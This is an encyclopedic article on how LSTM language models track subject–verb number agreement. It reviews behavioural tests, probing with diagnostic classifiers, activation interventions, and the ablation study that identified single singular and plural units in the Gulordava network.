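# Number-agreement units in LSTM language models

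## The agreement task and the network in which the units were found

Number-agreement units are single components of a neural language model that store whether a subject is singular or plural until the verb that has to match it. A language model assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the next word in a text. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the usual architecture for such models before the transformer replaced it. It processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) traced agreement between distant subjects and verbs in one LSTM largely to two of its 1,300 components. That network had been trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, without labels for subjects or plural nouns.

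### Agreement as a test of structure

An English third-person present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the boy greets" and "the boys greet". When the subject and verb are adjacent, a program can learn this rule by counting which forms occur together. The sentence "the boy near the cars greets" is harder because the noun next to the verb is plural. The verb is still singular because its subject is "boy", and "cars" is only part of a phrase describing the boy.

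Counting words back from the verb does not reliably find the right noun either, because the distance between them has no upper limit. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, extend "the girl thinks" to "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", and the sentence could be extended further. The right noun is the head of the subject phrase, and finding it in general requires some knowledge of how the words group into phrases. For this reason, linguists have long cited agreement as evidence that people represent sentences as hierarchies rather than strings. A network with no built-in representation of phrases is an interesting test case.

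An intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's is an attractor. The term comes from psycholinguistics: people, too, sometimes produce "the key to the cabinets are". Most of the experiments on single units use one simple pattern with room for an attractor, the NounPP task, in which a prepositional phrase separates subject and verb. It has four conditions, where the first letter gives the subject's number and the second letter that of the intervening noun:

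- SS: the boy near the car greets
- SP: the boy near the cars greets
- PS: the boys near the car greet
- PP: the boys near the cars greet

To score a language model, the experimenter feeds it the words before the verb and compares two probabilities. The model is right on the SP sentence if

$$P(\text{greets} \mid \text{the boy near the cars}) > P(\text{greet} \mid \text{the boy near the cars}).$$

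Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the model assigns the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, so random guessing scores 50%. For comparison, a rule that matches the verb to the most recent noun also scores 50%, because it is right in every SS and PP sentence and wrong in every SP and PS sentence. A rule that matches the verb to the first noun scores 100% in all four conditions, which matters for the dispute below.

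The comparison is lenient, because a model can pass it even when both probabilities are tiny and another word is far more likely than either. Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, tried a different rule on their own language model. They added up the probabilities of all verbs with the right number and compared the sum with that of all verbs with the wrong number. The model did far better when they compared only the two forms of the verb that actually occurred. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same scoring rule.

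### How an LSTM stores a value

A layer of an LSTM consists of units. Each unit holds one stored number, its cell state, and has three gates, each with a value between 0 and 1. For a whole layer, at word number *t* of the sentence, the computation is:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c)$$
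$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here *x* is the layer's input for the current word, and *h* with index *t* − 1 is the layer's output after the previous word. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. The function σ maps any value to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The first three lines compute the gates. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate *i* sets how much of the new value is added, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the cell state reaches other parts of the network. The fourth line computes the new value, called the candidate. The fifth line updates the cell state *c*, and the sixth computes the unit's output *h*.

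Suppose that a unit stores −1 at the word "boy", with its input gate at 1 and its forget gate at 0. Over "near the", the input gate is 0 and the forget gate is 1, so each step yields 1 × (−1) + 0 = −1. If the gates keep these values at "cars", the unit still stores −1. If they swap back, the candidate value for "cars", say +1, replaces the −1, and the unit loses its record of a singular subject. If −1 is still stored just before the verb, an output gate of 1 makes the unit output tanh(−1), about −0.76. With an output gate of 0, the unit would output 0 but keep the stored value.

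An LSTM unit can therefore hold a subject's number across a phrase, but only if its gates take suitable values at every word. The network computes these values with its weight matrices. A single entry of the forget-gate matrix sets how strongly one unit's previous output opens or closes another's forget gate. If training produces the right weights, one unit can thus control when another keeps its stored value.

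### What the first study found in 2016

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, introduced agreement as a test for networks trained on real text. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb and used 9% for training and 90% for testing. Their main network was small, with a single layer of 50 units. They trained it directly on the task of predicting, from the words before the verb, whether the verb was singular or plural.

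The network made errors in 0.83% of cases. This rate overstates its ability, because most sentences are easy. A version that received only the common nouns of each sentence, and so had almost no syntax to use, erred in just 4.2%. Sentences with attractors are a better test. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, and with four attractors in a row it reached 17.6%. The nouns-only version was wrong up to 84% of the time on those sentences, far worse than guessing, so the full network must have used something besides the sequence of nouns. It relied heavily on function words, though. With one attractor inside a relative clause, it erred in 9.9% of cases when a word such as "that" opened the clause and in 25% when the word was omitted.

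Linzen and colleagues then trained a network of the same size as a language model, with no explicit information about number. Overall it erred in 6.78% of cases, eight times as often as the network trained directly on agreement, and it did worse than chance on sentences with several attractors. A far larger model from Google, with 8,192 units in each of two layers, still got 28.5% of cases wrong with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is not enough to teach an LSTM agreement, and that it needs direct training on the task.

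The same paper takes a first look at individual units. It uses 80 sentence openings such as "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy", which differ in one function word. The next verb must agree with "toys" after "of" but with "boy" after "that". The paper plots the activation of all 50 units word by word, and several show a readable pattern. Unit 1 tracked the number of the main subject through a prepositional phrase, reset at "that", and then tracked the number of the new subject. In a longer example, "the houses that the man from the office across the street", the effect of the reset faded and the network predicted the wrong number. Unit 46 tracked the number of the main subject throughout, and Unit 27 tracked that of the most recent noun. Unit 0 reliably indicated whether the sentence was inside an embedded clause.

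These units are similar to the ones researchers later found in language models, and the finding deserves more credit than it usually gets. But the network was trained only to predict the number of verbs, so a unit devoted to number is less surprising there than in a model that has to predict every word of an encyclopedia. The earlier researchers also only observed the units, without changing any of them to see whether the network's answers changed, and they said that the analysis "only scratches the surface".

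### The Gulordava network

Two years later Gulordava and four colleagues, including Linzen, asked again whether language-model training is enough. They took 90 million words and punctuation marks of Wikipedia text in each of four languages: English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian. They kept the 50,000 most frequent words in each language as the vocabulary and replaced the rest with a marker for unknown words. They then trained 68 LSTM variants per language on next-word prediction alone.

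Nearly all the early work on units studied the English network that they released. It turns each word into a list of 650 numbers, passes the list through two layers of 650 units each, and converts the output of the second layer into probabilities for the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. Lakretz and colleagues number the units from 1 to 650 in the first layer and from 651 to 1,300 in the second. Each unit in the second layer has its own weight to every word in the vocabulary, so it can directly raise the probability of "greets" and lower that of "greet".

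The authors drew the test sentences from grammatically annotated collections, with at least three words between the two agreeing items. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model might choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. To keep models from using meaning in this way, the authors also made nine nonsense versions of each sentence, replacing every content word with a random one of the same grammatical type. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", which has the same grammar but makes no sense.

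Averaged over the five best English networks, accuracy was 81.0% on ordinary sentences and 74.1% on nonsense. Simpler models show what these figures are worth:

| English model | Ordinary | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent verb form | 65.9% | 42.5% |
| Five-word counts | 63.4% | 43.4% |
| LSTM limited to five words | 70.2% | 58.2% |
| Full LSTM | 81.0% | 74.1% |

The gap between the last two rows is the best evidence here that the network uses information from more than five words back. In Italian, the LSTM scored 92.1% and 85.5%, while native speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% and 88.4%.

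The well-known English result is shaky. The ordinary test set held only 41 sentences, so a single sentence moves the score by more than two points. Only one of the set's two constructions tested agreement between a subject and its verb, across an embedded clause. On that construction, accuracy fell from 89.6% on ordinary sentences to 68.7% on nonsense ones. On the other, agreement between two verbs joined by a conjunction, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, because some of the ordinary sentences were ambiguous ("if you have any questions or need/needs"). The overall drop of seven points averages these two opposite changes. In Italian, accuracy on subject–verb agreement across a clause fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%, so the evidence for an abstract rule is much stronger there than in the English network, which later studies examined.

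Lakretz and colleagues later measured the network's accuracy at 93.9% on the larger English test set from 2016. Whatever its limits with nonsense sentences, it handles agreement in real ones often enough to make its method worth studying.

### Syntax or shortcuts

In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) independently reached the same conclusion about language-model training. They trained LSTMs of several sizes on the 2016 data and attributed the 2016 failure to the network being too small. The table gives error rates by number of attractors. They read the values marked ≈ off a chart in the 2016 paper.

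| Language model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units, 2016 | – | 32.6% | ≈50% | ≈65% | ≈70% |
| 50 units, 2018 | 2.4% | 8.0% | 15.7% | 26.1% | 34.65% |
| 150 units, 2018 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 14.3% | 17.6% |
| 350 units, 2018 | 1.3% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |

Size clearly helps, most of all on sentences with many attractors. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since on sentences with a single attractor the new network with 50 units made a quarter as many errors as the old one. Gulordava and colleagues pointed instead to careful tuning of the training settings, and the first two rows of the table support this.

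Next-word prediction can teach an LSTM to get agreement right, but there is more than one method of doing so, and Kuncoro and colleagues saw signs of a crude one. About 95% of their test sentences contain no attractor, so a rule based on word order is nearly always good enough. Even the best network's error rate grew tenfold from no attractors to four, as one would expect if it gave too much weight to recent nouns. Kuncoro and colleagues also tested a model that combines each finished phrase into a single representation before moving on. With four attractors, its error rate was 9.4%, compared with 13.8% for the best plain LSTM. An LSTM that received the same phrase structure only as extra symbols in the text did not improve. If plain LSTMs had already been working with phrases, building phrases in would probably not have helped so much.

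Bernardy and Lappin had raised a different suspicion, that LSTMs rely partly on knowing individual words, perhaps including which nouns go with which verbs. In their experiments, LSTMs with a vocabulary of 100,000 words did better at agreement than those with 100 words and grammatical labels in place of the rest. They had expected the labels to help by making the pattern stand out. Nonsense sentences address this suspicion, though only partly in English.

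Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, gave 384 participants sentence openings such as "the demo tape from the popular rock singers" and had them choose between "is" and "are". They tested LSTMs on the same openings. Both people and networks made errors when there was an attractor, a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number, and both made more errors when the subject was singular and the attractor plural. Openings with a relative clause, such as "the demo tape that promoted the rock singers", were much harder for the networks than those with "from", with error rates of up to 30%, but were if anything slightly easier for people.

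Linzen and Leonard suspected that the networks treated relative clauses as short, and tested this by lengthening the clause in "the lion that the tigers ate" to "the lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate". The verb inside the clause must agree with "tigers", and the verb after the clause must agree with "lion". In the longer version, "tigers" interfered less with the verb after the clause, as though the clause had clearly ended. But errors on the verb inside the clause increased. The networks more often made this verb agree with "lion" while the clause was still open, even though "tigers" came immediately before it. A reader who registers where a clause ends would show neither effect, whereas the networks relied on a graded expectation about clause length.

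That is good evidence of a shortcut, but those networks were trained directly on verb number, like the 2016 networks. The evidence does not show whether the Gulordava network relied on the same expectation.

A still simpler candidate is to carry forward the number of the first noun in the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues use this rule as their example of a superficial heuristic. For the debate over such heuristics, they cite Linzen and Leonard and a 2018 conference poster by Kuncoro and three co-authors, *The perils of natural behavioral tests for unnatural models*. The objection is hard to answer because the usual tests are bad at detecting such a rule. A model that followed it would score perfectly on the NounPP task, even with nonsense words, because the first noun remains the first noun whatever it means. Only a clause whose subject is some other noun, like the inner clause about the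 tigers, can distinguish the rule from the grammar.

Researchers continued to design such sentences. But a score shows only which of two verb forms the model gave the higher probability, and quite different internal procedures can produce the same score. The alternative is to examine the network's internal workings, and researchers had two main tools for this besides the plots of 2016.

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict some property from the network's internal activations. The experimenter records the activations at, say, the word "cars" in many sentences, labels each recording by whether the subject is singular or plural, trains the classifier on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*,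 developed the method for networks too large to understand by looking at plots. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that point, though the network may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a particular component. The experimenter disables the component, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and runs the agreement test again. If accuracy collapses, the network needed that component. A result of no change is harder to interpret, because the network may have used a second copy of the information stored elsewhere.

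These tools narrow the dispute to how the network processes a few words. Between "boy" and "greets", the Gulordava network has to retain the information that "boy" is singular while it processes "cars" with the same 1,300 units. It might spread that information over hundreds of units or store it in a handful, and the gates that protect it might respond to the structure of the sentence or only to which noun came first.

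## Reading and correcting number information with diagnostic classifiers

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used diagnostic classifiers to look for the subject's number in the Gulordava network at each word. They then used the same classifiers to alter the network's activations mid-sentence, and the network made fewer agreement errors afterwards. They meant this to show that the network uses the information the classifiers find, but the evidence is less complete than they thought.

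Giulianelli and colleagues started by repeating the agreement test. The network scored 78.1% on the ordinary sentences and 70.7% on the nonsense ones, compared with the published 81.0% and 74.1%, and they could not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the published figures are averages over five networks, while they tested a single released one.

### Finding the number in ten components

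They trained the classifiers on 1,000 sentences from the 2016 Wikipedia collection, all with five words between subject and verb. After every word, they recorded the output, the cell state, and the forget, input and output gates in both of the network's layers, which gave ten components with 650 values each. They labelled every recording as singular or plural, according to the main verb of its sentence, and trained a separate classifier for each component.

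They tested the classifiers on two sets of sentences, one where the network had preferred the correct verb form and one where it had preferred the wrong form. They aimed for 100 sentences per set and always had at least 50. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy, averaged over all words and several sentence patterns.

| Component | First layer, network right | First layer, network wrong | Second layer, network right | Second layer, network wrong |
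|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Cell state | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Forget gate | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Input gate | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Output gate | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Number is much easier to read from the second layer than from the first, and slightly easier to read from the cell state than from the other components. The gates do nearly as well, even though they store nothing. Each gate depends partly on the layer's previous output, so if that output contains the subject's number, the gates will tend to vary with it, whether or not the model uses that variation.

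The difference between sentences the network gets right and those it gets wrong is more informative. The labels always give the correct number, so a classifier that reads the value that decides the verb should go wrong on the same sentences as the network. There is no particular reason to expect this of a classifier that reads an unused copy of the number. The drop in accuracy from 0.91 to 0.65 for the second-layer cell state therefore suggests that the network uses the number information there. This is only a correlation, though, since a confusing sentence might corrupt both used and unused copies.

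### A surface code and a deep code

The classifiers did best at or just after the subject and the verb, and worse on the words in between. Yet the network must keep the subject's number across those words to get the verb right. Giulianelli and colleagues suspected that it stores the number there in a different form.

To test this, they borrowed the temporal generalisation matrix from neuroscience. They used sentences with the subject at position 0, an attractor at position 3 and the verb at position 6. They trained a separate classifier on the second-layer cell states at each position, then tested every classifier at every position to get a grid of accuracies. A classifier's accuracy at its own position shows whether grammatical number is encoded there, and its accuracy at other positions shows whether number is encoded in the same form there. For example, if the classifier from position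 0 fails at position 4 but the one trained at position 4 succeeds, number is present at position 4 in a form that the first classifier did not learn.

In sentences that the network got right, the classifiers from positions 1 to 5 worked well on each other's data, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The classifiers from the subject and the verb did poorly at other positions. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that the network uses a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a stable "deep" code that carries the number across the words between subject and verb. The classifier from position 4, one word past the attractor, generalised best. At that position they also tested each component's classifier on the other components, and found the deep code most clearly in the second layer's cell state and output. It took a similar form in both, as expected, because an LSTM computes a unit's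 output directly from its cell state.

The classifiers themselves may be partly responsible for the surface code. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a classifier can do just by recognising words. They gave each word a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained classifiers to predict these tags from the activations of ELMo, another LSTM language model. ELMo could not have learned random tags, so a classifier could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. A linear classifier scored 71.2% on this control task and 97.2% on real parts of speech. A classifier with a hidden layer scored 92.8% and 97.3%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear classifier but only 4.5 for the one with a hidden layer, so the latter's high accuracy on parts of speech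 is weak evidence about ELMo.

A classifier trained at the subject could also succeed by recognising the word itself, because "boy" is always singular and "boys" always plural. Its failure at later words might then mean only that it had learned to recognise nouns, and the deep code could also be present at the subject. This objection applies less to the deep code itself, because the current word, such as "near" or "the", gives no clue to the subject's number, so a classifier has to rely on information the network has carried forward.

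### What is different when the network fails

In sentences that the network got wrong, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject and the word after it, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the errors come partly from how the network encodes the subject. This is the most useful finding in the first half of the paper, because it would be natural to blame the attractor alone. The finding does not explain why these subjects cause errors. Some may be rare nouns that the network receives only as the marker for unknown words, which carries no number to encode.

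After the attractor, the classifiers' accuracy on these sentences fell below chance. A score well below chance shows that the network's states still contain information, because a classifier that is right 30% of the time would be right 70% of the time with its answers swapped. Giulianelli and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the states "contain no information anymore".

One simple explanation is that the attractor's number replaced the subject's in the cell states. The classifiers would then read the wrong number at positions 4 and 5, and the network would choose a verb to match the attractor, which is the error it made in all these sentences. But with only 50 to 100 sentences in the set, a score slightly under 50% could still be noise.

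### The correction, step by step

Since failed sentences already looked different at the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues intervened there:

1. They trained four classifiers to predict the verb's number, one each for the output and the cell state of the two layers.
2. They fed the network a test sentence up to and including the subject, then stopped it.
3. They applied the classifiers to the current activations and compared each prediction with the correct number.
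4. They moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the classifier's error.
5. They let the network process the rest of the sentence from the altered activations.

If *a* stands for the activations of one component and *E* for its classifier's error, step 4 is

$$a' = a - \eta \frac{\partial E}{\partial a}, \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

A logistic classifier makes this easy to follow. It computes the probability of a plural verb as *p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*), where *w* is a list of weights, one per unit. With the usual error function for such classifiers, the step becomes

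$$a' = a + \eta\,(y - p)\,w,$$

where *y* is 1 for a plural verb and 0 for a singular one. If the verb should be plural and the classifier gives a probability of 0.2, the activations move by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times *w*. If the classifier already gives 0.98, they move by only 0.01 times *w*. The correction therefore acts mainly on sentences where the classifier is wrong or unsure.

In the test sentence that begins "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher score than "suggests" before the correction (−5.70 and −5.75). After the correction, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69. The paper labels these scores as perplexities, but they look like logarithms of probabilities. If they are natural logarithms, "suggest" went from 6% more likely than "suggests" to about half as likely. The scores of the words in between barely changed. The sentence contains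 no plural noun, so an attractor did not cause the error.

The change also lasted into later words, where classifiers read the number more accurately, even from the gates, which the experimenters had not touched. On a small sample of text, the correction did not strongly affect how well the network predicted words in general.

Accuracy on the agreement test rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense ones. Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect very large, but the gain on the 41 ordinary sentences was only three correct answers, from 32 to 35. If each of those three changes were a coin toss, all three would go in the right direction one time in eight. The nonsense result is better evidence, with a gain of 18 correct answers out of 369, from 261 to 279. However, those 369 sentences are variants of the same 41, so they are not independent trials. The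 correction reduced errors by a third on ordinary sentences and by a sixth on nonsense ones.

Two details of the method also make the gains hard to judge. Giulianelli and colleagues chose the step size by trial and do not mention using separate sentences for this, which may have inflated the gains. They also do not specify which words' activations they used to train the four classifiers, which matters if the network encodes number differently at the subject than at later words.

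### What the correction shows about use

Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the classifiers pick up features "that are actually used by the LSTM". But to make the correction, the experimenters supply the correct number for the subject and push the activations towards it. An improvement shows that activity in this direction can influence the verb's number, but the network might normally rely on something else.

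Suppose the network's preference for a plural verb is *u* · *a*, where *a* is the vector of activations and *u* is a single direction. The correction then changes that preference by η(*y* − *p*)(*w* · *u*). As long as *w* · *u* is positive, every correction pushes the verb towards the right answer, even if most of *w* has no influence on the verb. The result is evidence that the classifier's direction overlaps with one that the network uses, but the two directions may differ.

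Giulianelli and colleagues do not report a comparison with random directions, which would help to measure the overlap. Later studies often include a control of this kind. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of what determines the language a model writes in, repeats its interventions with random vectors of the same length. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which covers agreement among other constructions, adapts Hewitt and Liang's control by pairing each context with unrelated, ungrammatical labels.

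The 2018 result still has value despite the missing control. Random disturbance would probably spoil correct answers at least as often as it repaired wrong ones, so it is a poor explanation for 18 extra correct sentences. But without the control, the result does not show how much more the classifier's direction affects the verb than other directions would.

### Removing and reversing the number

A more direct test of use is a kind of ablation that takes away the information instead of a component. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed such a test for BERT, a transformer that predicts words missing from a sentence. They train a linear classifier for some property and delete its direction *w* from the activations:

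$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

They then train a new classifier on what remains, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

Removing all linear information about the grammatical relations between words required deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Deleting 738 random directions as a control lowered it to 12.3%, so most of that damage had little to do with grammar. The difference was much larger for coarse parts of speech, where accuracy was 61.9% after the targeted deletion and 89.7% after the random one.

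Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A classifier could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Yet deleting this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, to 94.2%. Elazar and colleagues deleted it from the last layer, and they suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. Their result shows that a classifier can read information at a point where the model no longer needs it, not that phrase structure is irrelevant to BERT.

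Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied the same method to agreement. They deleted number either at the subject noun or at the placeholder for the missing verb, and measured how far BERT's agreement accuracy fell, in percentage points:

| BERT layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number deleted at the noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
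| Random directions at the noun | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number deleted at the verb's place | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 29 | 23 |
| Random directions at the verb's place | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This is good evidence that BERT uses the directions that classifiers find, but it also shows that a classifier can easily mislead. The noun's number was almost perfectly readable in every layer, but from layer 9 onwards deleting it at the noun did not harm agreement, because the information that mattered had moved to the verb's position. BERT also used different directions for nouns and verbs. When Lasri and colleagues deleted the verb directions at the noun, agreement was not impaired. A classifier trained at one point in a sentence may therefore find a code that the model does not use at another point, which is a risk in an LSTM with separate surface and deep codes.

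Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the number instead of deleting it. They found a few directions that encode number in BERT and changed the activation's value along each from λ to λ − αλ. Setting α to 1 erases the number, and setting it to 2 turns a singular value into an equally strong plural one. Unlike the 2018 correction, this method doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the model's activations determine the direction of the change.

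Changing the number information in layer 8 along eight directions took BERT from 91.7% correct verbs to 84.6% incorrect ones. The change used an α of 5, which moves each value to the opposite side, four times as far out as it was before and perhaps well outside its normal range. The side effects were small. The same change to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting them, while an equivalent change along eight random directions raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 52.8. This is the strongest reply to the objection that decodable number information may be unused, though it concerns BERT and not the LSTM.

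Deleting or reversing one property without changing others is difficult. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested six methods on subject–verb agreement in BERT. They used a second group of classifiers, trained on separate sentences, to measure whether each method fully changed the subject's number (completeness) and whether it left the intervening noun's number alone (selectivity). *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) follows the same protocol with a newer method.

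No method in Canby and colleagues' comparison was reliable in every layer, but those that switched the number to its opposite were far more reliable than those that deleted it. Three of the switching methods use a classifier's gradient, as Giulianelli and colleagues did, so the comparison supports this part of their 2018 technique. However, they checked selectivity only through general word prediction. Nobody would have noticed if the correction had, for instance, changed how the network stored the attractor's number when the attractor arrived.

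### Decodable information that a network does not use

Classifiers had trouble reading number from the Gulordava network when it chose the wrong verb. Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg (2018), in *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?*, got a different result in Basque, where endings on noun phrases mark number together with grammatical role. They removed these endings and trained an LSTM that reads sentences in both directions to restore them. A classifier read the noun's number with 95.0% accuracy when the network restored the right ending, and still reached 74.7% when it chose the wrong one. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the network often had the information it needed.

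The contrast with English is smaller than it looks. A wrong Basque ending can still have the right number. If the network predicts *-ak* where *-ek* is correct, it may have identified a plural and got only its role in the sentence wrong. The classifiers also had two hidden layers, so they could compute more of the number information themselves rather than just read it from the network's states.

In another test, a linear classifier had to tell whether a word belonged grammatically to its closest verb in sentences with the verb *da* ("is"). It scored 70.2% where the network got the ending right and 56.2% where it did not, which is below the 62.4% from always giving the more common answer. When it got the ending wrong, the network may therefore have encoded the noun's number but lost the information about which verb the noun went with.

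Recent experiments on other tasks confirm that the information classifiers can read from a model can differ from the information the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), classifiers could read three properties of nested brackets from small transformers: the depth of nesting, a distance, and which open bracket has to close next. Deleting the first two had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the model's access to the last open bracket ruined it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, classifiers could read the count from the image regions showing the objects, but altering those regions' activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the regions did affect the answer although classifiers could barely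 read the count there, so a low classifier score does not prove that a component is unimportant.

A single direction can also mix parts the model uses with parts it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into a short list of learned components, to split a classifier for true and false statements into features. The features closest to the classifier's direction were often not those that changed the model's behaviour. Choosing features by both activity and direction changed the behaviour nearly three times as often as choosing them by direction alone.

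Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of surplus in agreement. Removing certain plural features from the subject made Pythia-70m, a small transformer, produce singular verbs, but only some of the features that mark plural nouns in the model affect the verb. A classifier that separates singular from plural could use all of these features, and shifting the model's activations along the classifier's direction would succeed as long as it changed some of the features that affect the verb.

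The same applies to the Gulordava network, where each of the four classifiers used for the correction weighted 650 values at once. A classifier could give every unit some weight even if the network needed only one of them. To find out how many units the network needs, an experimenter has to disable them one at a time.

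## The singular unit and the plural unit found by ablation

Lakretz and colleagues disabled each of the Gulordava network's 1,300 units in turn and repeated the agreement test. Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on NounPP sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor from 92.0% to 48.0%. Removing unit 988 had a similar effect when the subject was singular and the attractor plural. No other unit had a comparable effect. The activity of the two units also matches what an LSTM would need to carry a subject's number past another noun. The evidence that these two units carry number is strong, but it is harder to establish by this method that the network keeps long-distance number mainly in them.

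### Seven kinds of test sentence

The authors generated their sentences from seven templates, which put more and more material between subject and verb:

| Task | Example | Words in between |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the boy greets the guy | 0 |
| Adv | the boy probably greets the guy | 1 |
| 2Adv | the boy most probably greets the guy | 2 |
| CoAdv | the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy | 3 |
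| NamePP | the boy near Pat greets the guy | 2 |
| NounPP | the boy near the car greets the guy | 3 |
| NounPPAdv | the boy near the car kindly greets the guy | 4 |

A program filled the templates with words drawn at random from small pools: 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs, 10 adverbs, 5 prepositions, 10 names and 10 nouns for locations. The words were chosen so that no combination would be absurd. The first four tasks have two conditions, singular and plural. NamePP also has two, because a name like "Pat" is always singular, and NounPP and NounPPAdv have four. With 600 sentences per condition, there are 10,800 sentences in total.

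They also tested the network on Gulordava and colleagues' sample of the natural Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. The sample has 2,000 sentences with no attractor, 2,000 with one, 2,000 with two, 1,329 with three and 347 with four. About three-quarters therefore contain an attractor, compared with roughly one in twenty in the full collection.

### Removing one unit at a time

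Removing one of the units that store the subject's number should severely reduce performance if there are only one or two such units, but should hardly matter if there are hundreds.

To disable a unit, Lakretz and colleagues set all the weights into and out of it to zero. This has the same effect on the rest of the network as fixing the unit's output at zero for every word. They did not retrain the other 1,299 units. Before each test, they ran three unrelated sentences through the network so that its cell states would start from ordinary values.

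The table gives accuracy in per cent. A dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

| Task | Condition | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Adv, 2Adv | S and P | 99.3–100 | – | – |
| CoAdv | S | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| CoAdv | P | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| NamePP | SS | 99.3 | – | – |
| NamePP | PS | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| NounPP | SS | 99.2 | – | – |
| NounPP | SP | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
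| NounPP | PS | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| NounPP | PP | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| NounPPAdv | SS | 99.5 | – | – |
| NounPPAdv | SP | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| NounPPAdv | PS | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| NounPPAdv | PP | 99.8 | – | – |
| Wikipedia sample | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

In the constructed sentences, removing unit 776 severely reduces agreement accuracy only when the subject is plural, and removing unit 988 does so only when it is singular. The authors therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit, and refer to them together as long-range number units. Both are in the second layer. The contrast between them is better evidence that they carry number information than either drop alone, because removing a unit that supported the network's processing generally would cause errors with both kinds of subject.

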